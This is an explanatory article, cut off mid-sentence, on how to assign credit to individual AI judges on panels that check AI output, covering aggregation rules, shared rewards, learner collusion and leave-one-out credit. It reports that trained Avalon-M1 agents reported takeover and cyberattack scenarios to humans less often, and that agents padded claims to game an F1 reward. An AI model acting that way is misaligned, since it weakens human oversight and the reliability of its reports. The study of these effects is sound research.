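# Assigning credit to individual judges when an AI oversight verdict comes from a panel

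## What does it mean to give one judge credit for a panel's verdict?

Developers of AI systems increasingly use other AI systems to check their output. A judge is a language model or a person that reads an answer, a summary or a piece of code and reports whether it is good. A single judge tends to miss certain kinds of error, so developers often ask several judges and combine their reports. These judges form a panel, their combined decision is the panel's verdict, and the procedure that turns reports into a verdict is the aggregation rule. *Office Comprehension Benchmark* (2026), for instance, uses a majority vote of three models (GPT-5.4 Thinking, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) to pass or fail individual assertions.

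Credit assignment is the problem of deciding how much each part of a system contributed to the system's result. It arises for a panel when the judges are meant to improve with experience. Suppose a panel of five approves a flawed answer over the objections of two judges. A training method that treats all five alike will discourage the two who objected along with the three who approved. Assessing each judge in isolation is also inadequate, because a judge can be accurate and still add nothing that the others did not already supply.

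### A panel of five

Suppose five judges read the same answer, and each reports the probability that it is flawed: A says 0.9, B 0.6, C 0.6, D 0.3 and E 0.2. The panel aggregates these reports by taking their mean, which is 0.52. That is above one half, so the verdict is "flawed". A majority vote would give the same verdict, three to two.

The two rules can give different verdicts. If A had reported 0.7, the mean would have been 0.48 and the verdict under averaging "sound", but a majority vote would still have returned "flawed", by three to two. A's degree of confidence affects the verdict only under averaging, so A's contribution depends on which rule the panel uses.

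Whether the panel did well depends on the checked answer, meaning the correct answer to the case as somebody established it independently of the panel. In case 1 the answer really is flawed. In case 2 it is sound, and the panel has raised a false alarm. The Brier loss turns this into a number. It is the squared difference between the reported probability and the truth, with 1 standing for "flawed" and 0 for "sound":

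- Case 1: (0.52 − 1)² = 0.2304
- Case 2: (0.52 − 0)² = 0.2704

A lower loss is better. A panel that always reported 0.5 would lose 0.25 whatever the truth, so this panel did slightly better than that in case 1 and slightly worse in case 2. A cruder score, 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for an incorrect one, would have counted the same five reports as a complete success in case 1 and a complete failure in case 2.

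### Fixed judges and trained judges

Most panels use fixed judges, which don't change after someone picks the models, writes their instructions and chooses the aggregation rule. Such a panel can be only slightly more accurate than its best judge. *SLMJURY* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) tested 16 small language models as judges of whether a solution was correct, then formed every possible panel of three from the five most accurate. The best majority vote was right 89.61 percent of the time, against 89.55 percent for the best single judge. This is probably partly because judges often make the same mistakes. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), leading models from different providers had a mean error correlation of 0.42 on a standard set of comparisons.

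Panels of fixed judges are also used to train other models. In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) trained a small model, Qwen3-4B-Base, to answer medical and scientific questions. A judge rated each answer against a written list of criteria, and the rating served as the reward. With one judge at a time, the trained model's score on HealthBench, a medical benchmark, ranged from 0.296 to 0.339 depending only on the judge. Liu and colleagues then averaged the ratings of two judges, Gemini-2.5-flash-lite and DeepSeek-V3.1, and the trained model scored 0.307. On their own, those judges had produced scores of 0.296 and 0.338, so the plain average did worse than the best single judge.

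The paper's own method, RaRE (Rubrics as Rewards with Ensembles), changes the aggregation rule by giving more weight to a judge whose probabilities concentrate on one rating and leaving out answers on which the two judges differ by more than a set threshold. With DeepSeek-V3.1 and GPT-4o-mini as the judges, RaRE scored 0.364 on HealthBench, compared with 0.330 for the weighting without the filter. On GPQA Diamond, a test of hard science questions, RaRE scored 0.412 and the best single judge scored 0.406, a difference that was not statistically significant.

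The HealthBench margin is more reliable, but it should be discounted slightly because Liu and colleagues chose the threshold on a sample of 1,000 prompts from the same benchmark, and GPT-4o-mini both graded the results and served as one of the two judges. When they had a model from another family regrade the answers, RaRE still came first. They also warn that the filter may discard answers where one judge correctly flags a safety problem that the other misses, which matters for oversight.

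*EvoLM* (2026) reports a similarly disappointing result for panels. Models trained with five small judges, whose ratings were combined in five different ways, scored between 66.2 and 67.7 percent, while a model trained with a single judge scored 69.3 percent. The suggested cause is poor calibration between judges: if one judge's high rating is equivalent to another's middling one, averaging them scrambles the order of the answers. The model that evaluated the results was also the usual training judge, which may have favoured the single-judge run.

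Both experiments freeze the judges and use the reward to train only the model that answers the questions. A judge that misled the panel will therefore keep misleading it in the same way, though perhaps with a smaller weight.

There is a standard way to train a single judge, and it doesn't require dividing credit. *Training LLM Judges from Language Feedback via Position-Selective Self-Distillation* (Hong, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes it. The judge sees a prompt and two candidate responses, reasons in writing, and names the better one. It receives a reward of 1 if its choice matches the recorded preference label and 0 otherwise.

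*JudgePanel* (Qian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to training a panel but doesn't quite do it. It trains one 14-billion-parameter model to write an entire panel discussion, in which several speakers evaluate an answer, argue and settle on a verdict. Part of the reward depends on whether an error began in the first evaluations, the discussion or the final judgment, so it allocates blame at least roughly. But the reward applies to the whole transcript, and no speaker has a separate one.

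### How a reward changes a judge

A reward is a number that says how well an attempt went. To learn from it, a language model needs some method for turning the number into a change in its internal parameters, and the usual choice is a policy gradient. The model makes an attempt by sampling, so that on another try it might have written something else. The method then shifts the parameters to make that attempt more likely if the reward was high, in proportion to the reward. Over many attempts, behaviour that tends to earn more becomes more common. In symbols, the update follows

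(R − b) × ∇ log π(a),

where π(a) is the probability that the model gave to its attempt a, ∇ log π(a) is the direction in parameter space that raises that probability, R is the reward, and b is a baseline, a quantity subtracted to reduce noise.

Subtracting a baseline from every reward is not obviously harmless. Suppose a judge votes "flawed" on a particular case in 80 percent of its attempts, and the answer is indeed flawed, so a "flawed" vote earns 1 and a "sound" vote earns 0. For simplicity, let the judge's only parameter be this probability of 0.8. As the parameter rises, the logarithm of the probability of voting "flawed" rises at a rate of 1/0.8 = 1.25, and that of voting "sound" falls at a rate of 1/0.2 = 5. Without a baseline, each "flawed" vote pushes the parameter up by 1.25 and each "sound" vote does nothing, so the average push is 0.8 × 1.25 = 1.

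Subtracting 0.2 from every reward keeps the average push at 1 and removes the variation between attempts. A "flawed" vote now pushes by 1.25 × 0.8 = 1, and a "sound" vote by −5 × −0.2 = 1. Subtracting any constant leaves the average unchanged because 0.8 × 1.25 equals 0.2 × 5, so the constant's effects on the two votes cancel on average. A poor choice of constant can still make the noise worse. Subtracting 0.8 gives pushes of 0.25 and 4, which again average 1 but vary far more than with no baseline.

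Li, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration*, prove the general version for a team of agents. Subtracting a baseline from the team's reward leaves an agent's average gradient unchanged, provided that the baseline does not depend on what that agent did in the attempt. If the trainer in the example broke this condition by subtracting 1 after every "flawed" vote and 0 after every "sound" vote, both votes would end up with a reward of zero and the judge would learn nothing. They also show that noise falls only if the baseline is closer to a certain ideal value than zero is.

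A common baseline is the average reward over several attempts at the same case. RaRE's filter relies on this baseline. Liu and colleagues set a disputed answer's reward to the average reward of the undisputed answers in its group, so subtracting the baseline leaves zero. For a panel, the choice of baseline becomes part of the credit scheme. Each judge's reward may depend on what four other judges did. Leave-one-out credit, for example, subtracts the result the panel would have had without that judge.

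### Whose performance, and against what?

Proposals for rewarding the members of a panel differ in two ways that are easy to confuse. The first is what the reward measures, which can be the panel's performance, the judge's own, or the difference the judge made to the panel's performance. The second is whether this is measured against the checked answer or the panel's own verdict.

| What the reward measures | Against the checked answer | Against the panel's own verdict |
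|---|---|---|
| The panel's result | Shared reward: every judge receives the same amount | Empty, since a panel always matches its own verdict |
| The judge's own report | Accuracy reward | Agreement reward |
| The difference the judge made | Leave-one-out credit and its relatives | Influence on the verdict, for better or worse |

A judge's accuracy is often a poor guide to how much it contributes to a panel's verdict. *Stopping and Routing LLM Judge Panels* (2026) describes a method for building panels one judge at a time. Under this method, a judge that does poorly alone can still be worth adding if it separates cases that the existing members lump together. A judge that copies an existing member is redundant, however accurate it is, yet a reward for accuracy would favour it over the weaker judge.

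The bottom right of the table also has diagnostic uses. *Office Comprehension Benchmark* removed each of its three judges in turn and measured how often the other two tied and how closely they agreed. Agreement beyond chance, on a scale where 1 is perfect, ranged from 0.58 to 0.77 across the pairs, which the evaluators took as evidence that no judge was superfluous. Because the exercise used no checked answers, it can show that a judge changes verdicts but not whether the changes are improvements.

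The choice of reference causes more trouble because everyday language blurs it. The instruction "reward each judge for agreeing with the outcome" is ambiguous. People who train language models usually take an outcome reward to mean a reward for being correct, and Hong and colleagues use "outcome-supervised" in that sense for judges scored against a preference label. But someone who runs a committee would take the outcome to be whatever the committee decided.

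In case 1 of the example, both readings of "outcome" reward the same judges. The panel's verdict is "flawed", the answer is flawed, and A, B and C voted "flawed". In case 2 the panel's verdict is again "flawed", but the answer is sound. If the outcome means the verdict, A, B and C get the reward again. If it means the checked answer, D and E get it. For any panel that decides by yes-or-no votes, the two instructions give identical rewards whenever the panel is right and opposite rewards whenever it is wrong. If a panel is right nine times in ten, nine out of ten entries in its reward record would be the same under either scheme. In the remaining entry, the choice of scheme determines whether the judges are trained to correct the panel's mistakes or to repeat them.

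Confusing the two is understandable, because the panel's verdict is always available without extra work, while a checked answer may need an expert, a laboratory test or a formal proof. If checked answers were plentiful, there would be less need for a panel. *JURY-RL* (2026) addresses the same shortage in a related problem, training a model to answer questions without an answer key. It takes the majority answer from the model's own attempts and rewards it only if a formal verifier confirms it. When the verifier cannot decide, *JURY-RL* penalises the majority answer and spreads reward over the minority answers. According to the paper, rewarding the majority answer anyway would be brittle and liable to make training collapse.

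### How much direct evidence is there?

As of early December 2026, no published experiment appears to have trained a panel of judges under several credit schemes and compared the results. Related work is also scarce. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026) surveys credit assignment in reinforcement learning (training by reward) for language models up to the end of July 2026, and only four of its 56 core methods concern several agents. Most research in the field is about which step or word in one model's long output deserves the credit.

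In the closest experiment, reported in *Recursive Collective Intelligence*, He, Cai and colleagues (2026) trained groups of four agents, all copies of the small model Qwen3.5-4B, to audit software documentation. Each collection of documents held twenty planted contradictions, and the group's report combined all its members' claims. Reports were scored by F1, a standard measure that combines precision (the share of claims that are true) and recall (the share of contradictions found). After 40 training steps on different documents, the groups performed as follows:

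| Reward during training | Recall (%) | Precision (%) | F1 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 6.2 | 33.3 | 10.5 |
| Each agent's own success | 5.5 | 12.2 | 7.7 |
| The team's result, shared by all | 8.3 | 15.3 | 10.9 |
| Mostly Shapley value | 9.2 | 58.4 | 15.9 |

An agent's Shapley value is its marginal contribution averaged over all the orders in which the group could have assembled. Here it made up three quarters of the reward, and the team's result made up the rest. Agents also passed part of their credit to colleagues whose messages they had cited. The ranking on precision was the same in groups of eight, where agents reached 9.4 percent when rewarded for their own success, 16.0 percent when rewarded for the team's result and 49.7 percent with the Shapley value, compared with 33.9 percent for untrained agents.

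Agents trained on their own success more than doubled their F1 when tested alone, but groups of them did worse than untrained groups. He and colleagues trace this to an incentive to add doubtful claims. Adding a claim raises expected F1 whenever its chance of being true exceeds half the current F1, so at an F1 of 10 percent, a claim with a 6 percent chance of being true is worth making. When four agents each pad their lists this way, their report is full of false alarms. Under the shared reward, meanwhile, an agent that contributes only false claims receives as much as the agents that found the contradictions.

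That explains the two failures better than it explains the success. The same threshold applies to the group's F1, which the Shapley values divide up, so the threshold gives agents little reason to become as selective as they did. During the first ten training steps under this kind of credit, precision on the training documents fell from 0.25 to 0.20. The quantities are also small. A recall of 9.2 percent means finding fewer than two of twenty contradictions, and the comparison used 16 sets of documents with two random seeds.

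Such an audit also differs from a panel because its combined list includes every member's false claims, whereas a majority vote can overrule a mistaken judge and an average dilutes the mistake. Careless members therefore probably do more damage in the audit than they would in a panel of five. The experiment is good evidence that the choice of credit scheme can determine whether training helps or harms a group, but much weaker evidence about which scheme a voting panel should use.

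Li and colleagues offer a second comparison, using one model that writes out its thinking on a mathematics problem and another that produces the final answer. Replacing the shared reward with leave-one-out credit improved scores on the main test by 1.0 to 2.2 percentage points across four base models. On other tests, some scores rose and others fell. The two models work in sequence, and neither evaluates anything.

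The rest of the relevant work comes from less closely related fields. Researchers in ensemble learning, who combine the predictions of several models, have long compared training the members jointly on their average with training them one by one. *Improving the Optimisation Landscape for Particle Mixtures* (2026) continues that work for members whose probabilities are averaged, as in the five-judge example. Its members are trained on known answers, so the results apply best where checked answers are plentiful. Most methods for dividing a team's reward come from multi-agent reinforcement learning, where researchers usually test them on agents that act in a shared environment instead of voting on a common question.

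Most experience with assigning credit without checked answers comes from work with people. Crowdsourcing platforms have had to pay workers for labels that nobody could verify one by one. Mechanism design, the branch of economics that studies how rules shape behaviour, has theorems on when such payments make honest reporting worthwhile. These theorems generally assume a reporter who understands the payment rule and picks the best response to it. A model under training does neither, though enough policy-gradient updates may lead it to the same behaviour.

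## What happens when every judge is trained on the panel's combined result?

The simplest way to train a panel is to score its verdict and give every judge that score as its reward. Under any aggregation rule, a change in one judge's behaviour then raises that judge's expected reward exactly when it raises the panel's expected score. This method also doesn't require working out which judges deserve credit for the verdict.

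Wolpert and Tumer (1999), in *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence*, set two requirements for the private objectives of learning programs that serve one overall goal. Each program should be realistically able to optimise its own objective, and together the programs should score well on the overall measure. A shared reward aligns the programs with the overall measure because each is trained directly on it. It is less clear that a program can realistically optimise this reward, which also depends on what all the others did.

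### Noise from the other judges

Suppose that the panel's reward is a sum of n contributions, one from each judge:

R = X₁ + X₂ + … + Xₙ

If the n judges' contributions are independent, each with variance σ², their variances add, so the reward has variance nσ². Each judge's own behaviour therefore explains 1/n of the variation in its reward, and the other judges' behaviour explains the rest. The judge's own share is 1/9 in a panel of nine and 1/100 in a panel of a hundred.

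Policy-gradient training deals with this noise by averaging over attempts. The other judges' contributions are the same on average whether a given judge is right or wrong, so they eventually cancel, but this can take many attempts. Suppose each judge contributes 1 when it is right and 0 when it is wrong, and is right half the time. Being right then adds 1 to a judge's reward on average, whatever the size of the panel. With nine judges, the trainer needs about 32 attempts at the same case before this difference is twice its standard error, and with a hundred judges it needs about 400.

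Yang and Liu (2026) give a more general version in *Descent-Guided Policy Gradient for Scalable Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning*. With N agents, the variance of each agent's gradient estimate is roughly a term for its own exploration plus (N − 1) times a term for the noise from each other agent, so the number of attempts has to grow with N to keep the error constant. To address this, they add guidance from an analytical model of the system, such as queueing theory for a group of servers, and the method worked with up to 1,500 agents. An equivalent for judges is hard to identify, since a formula that described good verdicts in advance would make the panel unnecessary.

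An ordinary baseline, the average reward for a case, removes the noise that comes from some cases being harder than others, but not the noise from the other judges' random variation within a case. *Settling the Variance of Multi-Agent Policy Gradients* (2021) proves that the excess variance is the squared distance between the baseline in use and the best possible one, multiplied by a factor that depends on the agent's own policy. The best baseline changes with what the other agents did on that attempt, so no constant can match it, but leave-one-out credit is one way to get closer.

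The sum is a simplification, and a majority vote weakens the signal further because many votes leave the verdict unchanged. If nine judges vote independently and at random, one judge's vote explains about 7.5 percent of the variance in whether the verdict is right, compared with 11 percent under the sum. The assumption of independence is more reasonable than it looks, because separate models that do not communicate sample their reports independently on any given case, even though they tend to err on the same cases. For a panel of three to nine judges, the noise probably makes training slower and more expensive but not impossible.

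### Free-riding

In case 1 of the five-judge example, where the answer is flawed, the panel's Brier loss is 0.2304. Judge A, which reported 0.9, receives the same shared reward as D and E, which reported 0.3 and 0.2 and so wrongly leaned toward the answer not being flawed. If 0.2304 is lower than the panel's average loss on this case, the update makes D's report of 0.3 more likely, along with A's 0.9.

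Training should correct this error over many attempts. If D had reported 0.9, the mean would have been 0.64 and the loss 0.1296, so D's reward tends to be higher when D does better. But this incentive may be weak relative to the noise, and in the meantime D is free-riding, because it gets the same reward as the judges that got the case right. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) lists free-riding among the recurring failures of language-model teams and equates it with the older "lazy agent" problem in reinforcement learning.

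The shared reward may not be the only cause of lazy agents. *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning* (2025) found them in teams that reason together and traced them to how the loss is structured for multi-turn tasks in GRPO, a policy-gradient method that uses a group's average reward as its baseline. The paper's remedy includes a measure of each agent's causal influence. *Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?* (Yang, Mallick and colleagues, 2025) argues that treating every message in a successful run as valid leaves redundancy and free-riding unpenalised. Its proposal is theoretical, with no experiments.

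*Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course et al., 2026) is a substantial counterexample. It trained a 120-billion-parameter model to work as an organisation of up to nine agents, made up of a chief executive and the specialists it hires. Every token from every agent received the same collective training signal, with no estimate of each agent's contribution. The average score on 16 held-out benchmarks rose from 46.3 to 51.8 percent over 200 steps of reinforcement learning. The paper contrasts this approach with Kimi K2.5, whose developers trained only the coordinating agent and froze its subagents, partly because they considered credit assignment too ambiguous.

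The result means that free-riding does not necessarily stop a group from improving. The experiment included no comparison with individual credit, so it does not show that individual credit would have been useless. All nine agents also ran on the same parameters, which is not true of many panels. In the sum model above, sharing parameters offsets the noise added by a larger group. Each attempt supplies n updates to the same parameters, so the useful signal grows n-fold. The noise in each update grows as √n, and combining n roughly independent updates multiplies it by another √n, so the noise also grows n-fold. The ratio of signal to noise therefore stays the same as the group grows. If the judges had separate parameters, each would get only one update per attempt, and the ratio would fall as the group grew.

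As training went on, the agents continued to refuse harmful actions but reported to humans less often in two of three test scenarios, one involving a takeover and the other a cyberattack. Zarov and colleagues suspect that this side effect arose because training never rewarded such reports, though their experiments do not isolate the cause.

### The error of an averaged verdict

If the judges report probabilities, the panel averages them and the checked answer is known, a trainer can directly calculate how a small change in each report would change the panel's loss. The trainer then doesn't have to try random reports and average out the noise. Ensemble researchers call this joint training. In independent training, each member minimises its own loss, and the panel averages the members' outputs only afterwards.

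Joint training does worse in most published comparisons, even though it optimises the quantity people will use to assess the ensemble. Splitting the panel's error into two parts helps explain why.

Write p̄ for the mean report and y for the truth. A judge's error is its distance from the mean plus the mean's distance from the truth:

pᵢ − y = (pᵢ − p̄) + (p̄ − y)

Squaring this gives two squares and a cross term, 2(pᵢ − p̄)(p̄ − y). Averaged over the judges, the cross term is zero, because the distances from the mean add up to zero. What remains is

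average of (pᵢ − y)² = average of (pᵢ − p̄)² + (p̄ − y)²

or, after rearrangement,

panel error = average individual error − spread,

where the spread is the variance of the reports around their mean. Jeffares, Crabbé and colleagues (2023), in *Joint Training of Deep Ensembles Fails Due to Learner Collusion*, credit this identity to Anders Krogh and Jesper Vedelsby, who published it in the 1990s. In case 1 the numbers are:

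| Judge | Report | Squared error | Squared distance from the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.1444 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.16 | 0.0064 |
| C | 0.6 | 0.16 | 0.0064 |
| D | 0.3 | 0.49 | 0.0484 |
| E | 0.2 | 0.64 | 0.1024 |
| Mean | 0.52 | 0.292 | 0.0616 |

The panel's error is 0.292 − 0.0616 = 0.2304, as before. In case 2, where the answer is sound, the average individual error is 0.332 and the spread is still 0.0616, so the panel's error is 0.2704. The spread depends only on the reports, so calculating it doesn't require knowing whether the answer is sound.

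Under averaging, the panel never does worse than its average member, and it does better by the amount of the spread. Majority voting doesn't guarantee this. In case 1, 40 percent of the judges are wrong but the verdict is right, so disagreement helped. In case 2, 60 percent are wrong and so is the verdict, which is worse than picking a judge at random.

### Joint against independent training

Jeffares and colleagues use the identity to build a training objective that runs smoothly from one method to the other:

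average individual error − β × spread

For β between 0 and 1, the objective is a weighted average, (1 − β) × average individual error + β × panel error, so β = 0 gives independent training and β = 1 gives joint training. Values above 1 are unsafe. The paper proves that the objective then has no lower limit for losses that can grow without bound, because members can increase the spread faster than the penalty for their errors grows.

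Case 1 shows the effect of β. Independent training pushes each report towards 1 in proportion to the judge's own error, so the push on E's report, with an error of 0.8, is eight times as strong as the push on A's, with an error of 0.1. Joint training pushes all five reports equally, in proportion to the panel's error of 0.48. At β = 0.5, the push is proportional to 0.29 for A and 0.64 for E.

The main comparison used ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. Jeffares and colleagues trained ensembles of eight kinds of neural network from scratch, averaged the members' probabilities, and measured how often the ensemble's top prediction was right.

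| Member network | Members | Independent (%) | Joint (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 5 | 68.10 | 62.74 |
| ResNet-34 | 3 | 73.11 | 68.91 |
| DenseNet | 3 | 70.62 | 60.81 |
| ShuffleNet V2 (half width) | 10 | 61.00 | 53.41 |
| ShuffleNet V2 (full width) | 5 | 68.56 | 61.96 |
| SqueezeNet | 5 | 56.25 | 42.69 |
| MobileNet V3-small | 5 | 67.43 | 57.34 |
| MobileViT | 3 | 61.29 | 54.69 |

Independent training did better in every comparison, by 4.2 to 13.6 percentage points. Further experiments on smaller image collections gave the same ranking, whether the ensemble averaged probabilities or the raw scores used to compute them. Independent training is still used. For example, *TabLoRA* (2026), an ensemble method for tabular data, trains its members on the average of their individual losses and averages their outputs only when making predictions.

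### Learner collusion

The explanation that Jeffares and colleagues propose is learner collusion. Members can shift their predictions in opposite directions so that the shifts cancel in the average. The ensemble then looks diverse, although its members have learned nothing different from one another. (The term does not imply any intention.)

Suppose B moves from 0.6 to 0.9 in case 1, and C from 0.6 to 0.3. The mean stays at 0.52 and the panel's error at 0.2304, while the spread rises from 0.0616 to 0.0976 and the average individual error from 0.292 to 0.328. But the panel has become fragile. Without B, the mean of the remaining four judges would have been 0.5 before the shift. After the shift it would be 0.425, and the verdict would be "sound".

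Jeffares and colleagues looked for signs that collusion happens in practice in ensembles of five to twenty small networks, which they trained to predict numerical values on four tabular datasets.

- **Excessive spread.** The spread stayed fairly low for most values of β and rose steeply as β approached 1, often to well above the ensemble's own error. The members were then much further from each other than their average was from the truth.
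- **Constant offsets.** A member that always predicts too high, balanced by one that always predicts too low, is the crudest form of collusion. Subtracting each member's constant offset leaves the ensemble's predictions unchanged. Under joint training, this typically removed about half of the spread.
- **Dependence on particular members.** The experimenters removed a random 20, 40 or 60 percent of the members at test time, a hundred times for each model. The ensemble's error rose sharply if β was near 1 and only slightly otherwise.

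These tests are good because an ensemble whose members had really specialised would probably not show so many constant offsets. The link to poor performance on new data is less certain. On image data, jointly trained ensembles had a larger gap between training and test loss. But on one of the four tabular datasets, the spread rose sharply and the test error hardly changed, apparently because a single input contained almost all the useful information.

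The third test may matter most for a panel of AI judges. Services fail and providers retire models, so a panel should be able to lose a member without its verdicts becoming much worse.

### Are identical gradients to blame?

Stefan Lee and colleagues proposed an older explanation in 2015, that joint training sends every member the same gradient. This is exactly true when the ensemble averages raw scores, because the loss depends only on the mean score and each member's score affects that mean equally. A member that was right therefore receives the same correction as one that was wrong.

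Jeffares and colleagues give two reasons why identical gradients cannot be the whole cause. First, joint training still fails when the ensemble averages probabilities instead, even though its members then receive different gradients. Second, identical gradients still point towards lower ensemble loss. The best solution to the joint objective would have a training loss at least as low as that of the independently trained ensemble, so it remains to be explained why training reaches a worse one.

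*Improving the Optimisation Landscape for Particle Mixtures* gives a different answer for averaged probabilities, using the log loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the truth. Under joint training, a member's share of the correction on each case is proportional to the probability it already gave to the right answer. In case 1, those probabilities add up to 2.6, so A gets 0.9/2.6, or 35 percent. B and C get 23 percent each, D gets 12 percent and E gets 8 percent. If E had reported 0.01, its share would have been 0.4 percent. A confidently mistaken judge therefore receives almost no correction if another judge was right, a problem the paper calls responsibility starvation.

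To test this, the researchers trained ensembles of eight low-rank adapters, small sets of additional parameters attached to a shared language model, on 170,300 multiple-choice questions. With Qwen3-4B as the shared model, the ensemble's loss on the training questions was 0.2610 after joint training and 0.0039 after independent training. Joint training did far worse even though it minimised the ensemble's loss directly, and overfitting cannot explain the gap because both losses were measured on the training questions. With Llama 3.2-3B, three of the eight jointly trained members gave the same answer to every question on one benchmark, and every member did worse than uniform guessing by log loss, even though their average predicted well.

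### How far the finding carries

In both explanations, joint training constrains the average but not how the members produce it. The explanations differ on whether the harm appears during training or only on new data. Jeffares and colleagues have some evidence for both, since their jointly trained image classifiers also learned more slowly.

Özdogan, Bronstein and colleagues (2026), in *Logit Averaging During Training Sets a New State of the Art*, raise a valid objection to the collusion account. If members move apart without changing their average, their individual errors increase by as much as their spread, as happened when B and C moved, so joint training gains nothing from collusion. The appendix to the original paper in effect supports this, because it shows that any set of offsets that leaves the average on target minimises the loss. It is more accurate to say that joint training does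 not penalise collusion. With B and C, the penalty is 0.036 under independent training, 0.018 at β = 0.5 and zero at β = 1. This fits the observation that trouble usually starts only when β is close to 1.

Özdogan and colleagues also found a task on which joint training works. They trained a network to identify speech sounds and words from recordings of brain activity, with 10 or 100 recordings of the same sound or word in each group. Averaging the network's scores within a group before computing the loss gave the best results in six of seven settings. With groups of 100, the jointly trained network identified 64.1 percent of speech sounds, while a network trained on single recordings, with its predictions averaged afterwards, identified 11.3 percent. Joint training did worse on a task with imagined digits, scoring 41.8 percent compared with 52.6 percent for independent training.

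These "members" were all one network applied to different recordings. That rules out the simplest form of collusion, because the same parameters cannot add a constant offset to one member and subtract it from another. The result is therefore most relevant to panels made of copies of a single model. The group's predictions tended to be better calibrated, but predictions from single recordings were consistently worse calibrated, so even in such a panel, people who read the individual judges' reports as well as the verdict would be worse informed.

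The harm from joint training also depends on the panel's size and the judges' ability. *Improving the Optimisation Landscape for Particle Mixtures* reports that doubling the ensemble from 8 to 16 members raised the jointly trained Llama 3.2-3B's loss on new questions from 0.6104 to 0.9596. Joint training did less harm to stronger base models. It left the weakest, Llama 3.2-1B, at the 37 percent accuracy it had before any training, whereas Qwen3-4B lost less than two percentage points compared with the best mixed objective. All four models had between 1 and 4 billion parameters, so the harm might be smaller still for a panel of today's leading models. Such a panel would still be vulnerable, because a judge's share of the correction depends on the case, and even a strong judge assigns little probability to the correct answer when it is confidently wrong.

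### Partly joint training

Adding a small amount of individual loss appears to prevent most of the damage. When the same experiments weighted the individual losses at 10 percent and the ensemble's loss at 90 percent, the training loss with Qwen3-4B fell from 0.2610 to 0.0199. On new questions, the loss with Llama 3.2-3B fell from 0.6104 to 0.4271, and it barely worsened when the ensemble grew to 16. The mix helps because every member now receives a fixed minimum share of the correction on every case. With five judges and a 10 percent weight, that minimum is 2 percent, about five times what E would otherwise have received after reporting 0.01.

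It is less certain that a mixture is better than fully independent training. On three of the four language models, some mixture had the lowest loss on new questions, but for Llama 3.2-1B every mixture was at least 4.7 percentage points less accurate than independent training. The experimenters trained each configuration only once and could not identify a best weight. Jeffares and colleagues found the lowest test loss at intermediate values of β for ensembles of small image networks, but still recommend independent training as the usual choice. They also tried leaving out random members during joint training, so that no member could rely on another to cancel its errors. The spread fell, but each member saw less data and became weaker, and the ensemble did not improve.

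Judges trained independently can also still disagree in useful ways. In *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026) measured the spread between separately trained language models, defined as the members' average loss minus the ensemble's loss. When model size increased tenfold, the spread fell by roughly 24 to 37 percent, depending on the model family, but the avoidable error left after averaging fell by more, 42 to 53 percent. Averaging therefore removes a larger share of the avoidable error as models grow, even though nobody trained these models to disagree.

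None of these ensembles consisted of judges that reason in writing and then sample a vote, so the size of the effects may not carry over. The weakness of the objective should still carry over, because a shared reward equal to minus the panel's Brier loss has the same optimum as joint training under that loss and also does not penalize errors that cancel. The corresponding remedy would be to add some reward for each judge's own accuracy. This would need no additional labels, since scoring the panel's verdict already requires the checked answer.

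Judges that discuss a case before voting are a partial exception to the argument for training them separately. *MAPoRL* (2025) analyses a simple game in which two agents choose whether to collaborate. If an agent trains with a fixed partner that seldom collaborates, its best strategy is often to work alone, so it never learns to work with a better partner. Judges that discuss cases may likewise need to train together, but the trainer can still reward them differently.

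## What does leave-one-out credit measure?

The most direct way to reward judges differently for the same verdict is to pay each of them for the difference it made. Leave-one-out credit compares the panel's result with the result it would have had without a given judge. If G is the panel's score on a case, then

credit of judge i = G(all reports) − G(all reports except judge i's)

Researchers in multi-agent reinforcement learning call this a difference reward and trace it to David Wolpert and Kagan Tumer. Their paper *Optimal Payoff Functions for Members of Collectives* compares the shared reward to stock options, which align employees with their company but work less well in large companies, where employees can hardly see how their own work affects the share price. A difference reward keeps the alignment and removes much of what everyone else contributed.

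### The credits of the five judges

Let G be minus the panel's Brier loss, so that higher is better. In case 1, where the answer is flawed, the five reports average 0.52 and the loss is 0.2304. Without A, the other four average 0.425 and the loss is 0.3306. A therefore reduced the loss by 0.100, and that is its credit. The same calculation for every judge gives:

| Judge | Report | Mean of the other four | Credit in case 1 (flawed) | Credit in case 2 (sound) |
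|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.425 | +0.100 | −0.090 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.500 | +0.020 | −0.020 |
| C | 0.6 | 0.500 | +0.020 | −0.020 |
| D | 0.3 | 0.575 | −0.050 | +0.060 |
| E | 0.2 | 0.600 | −0.070 | +0.090 |

D and E received the same shared reward as A in case 1. With leave-one-out scoring, they lose credit in that case because their reports pulled the average away from the truth, but they gain credit for the same reports in case 2.

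Let s be the shift that a judge causes in the mean, and e the distance from the other judges' mean to the truth. The judge's credit is then s × (2e − s). For A in case 1, s is 0.095 and e is 0.575, which gives 0.100 again. So a report gets the most credit when the other judges are badly wrong, and little when they are nearly right.

The credit also depends on the other judges. If the other four had averaged 0.7 in case 1, B's report of 0.6 would have lowered the mean to 0.68 and earned −0.012, even though B leaned the right way. Leave-one-out credit measures the marginal effect of one report on one verdict, with the other reports held fixed, so it is not a rating of the judge.

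### Removing a judge or replacing its report

Some aggregation rules do not work well with a judge missing. For example, a majority vote of five becomes a vote of four, which can tie. The trainer can replace the missing judge's report with a default, but the choice of default changes every judge's credit. With a default of 0.5, A's credit in case 1 falls from 0.100 to 0.083. With a default of 0, all five judges get positive credit in case 1, including D (+0.061) and E (+0.040), because the answer is flawed and even a report of 0.2 is better than a report of 0, which means certainty that the answer is sound.

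The sign of a credit therefore means little on its own, but the default does not affect the difference in credit between two reports the same judge might have made. If D had reported 0.9 instead of 0.3, its credit would have been 0.1008 higher under any of these defaults, and the panel's loss would have been lower by the same amount.

Wolpert and Tumer also define a variant that subtracts the average result over everything the judge might have reported, weighted by how likely each report was:

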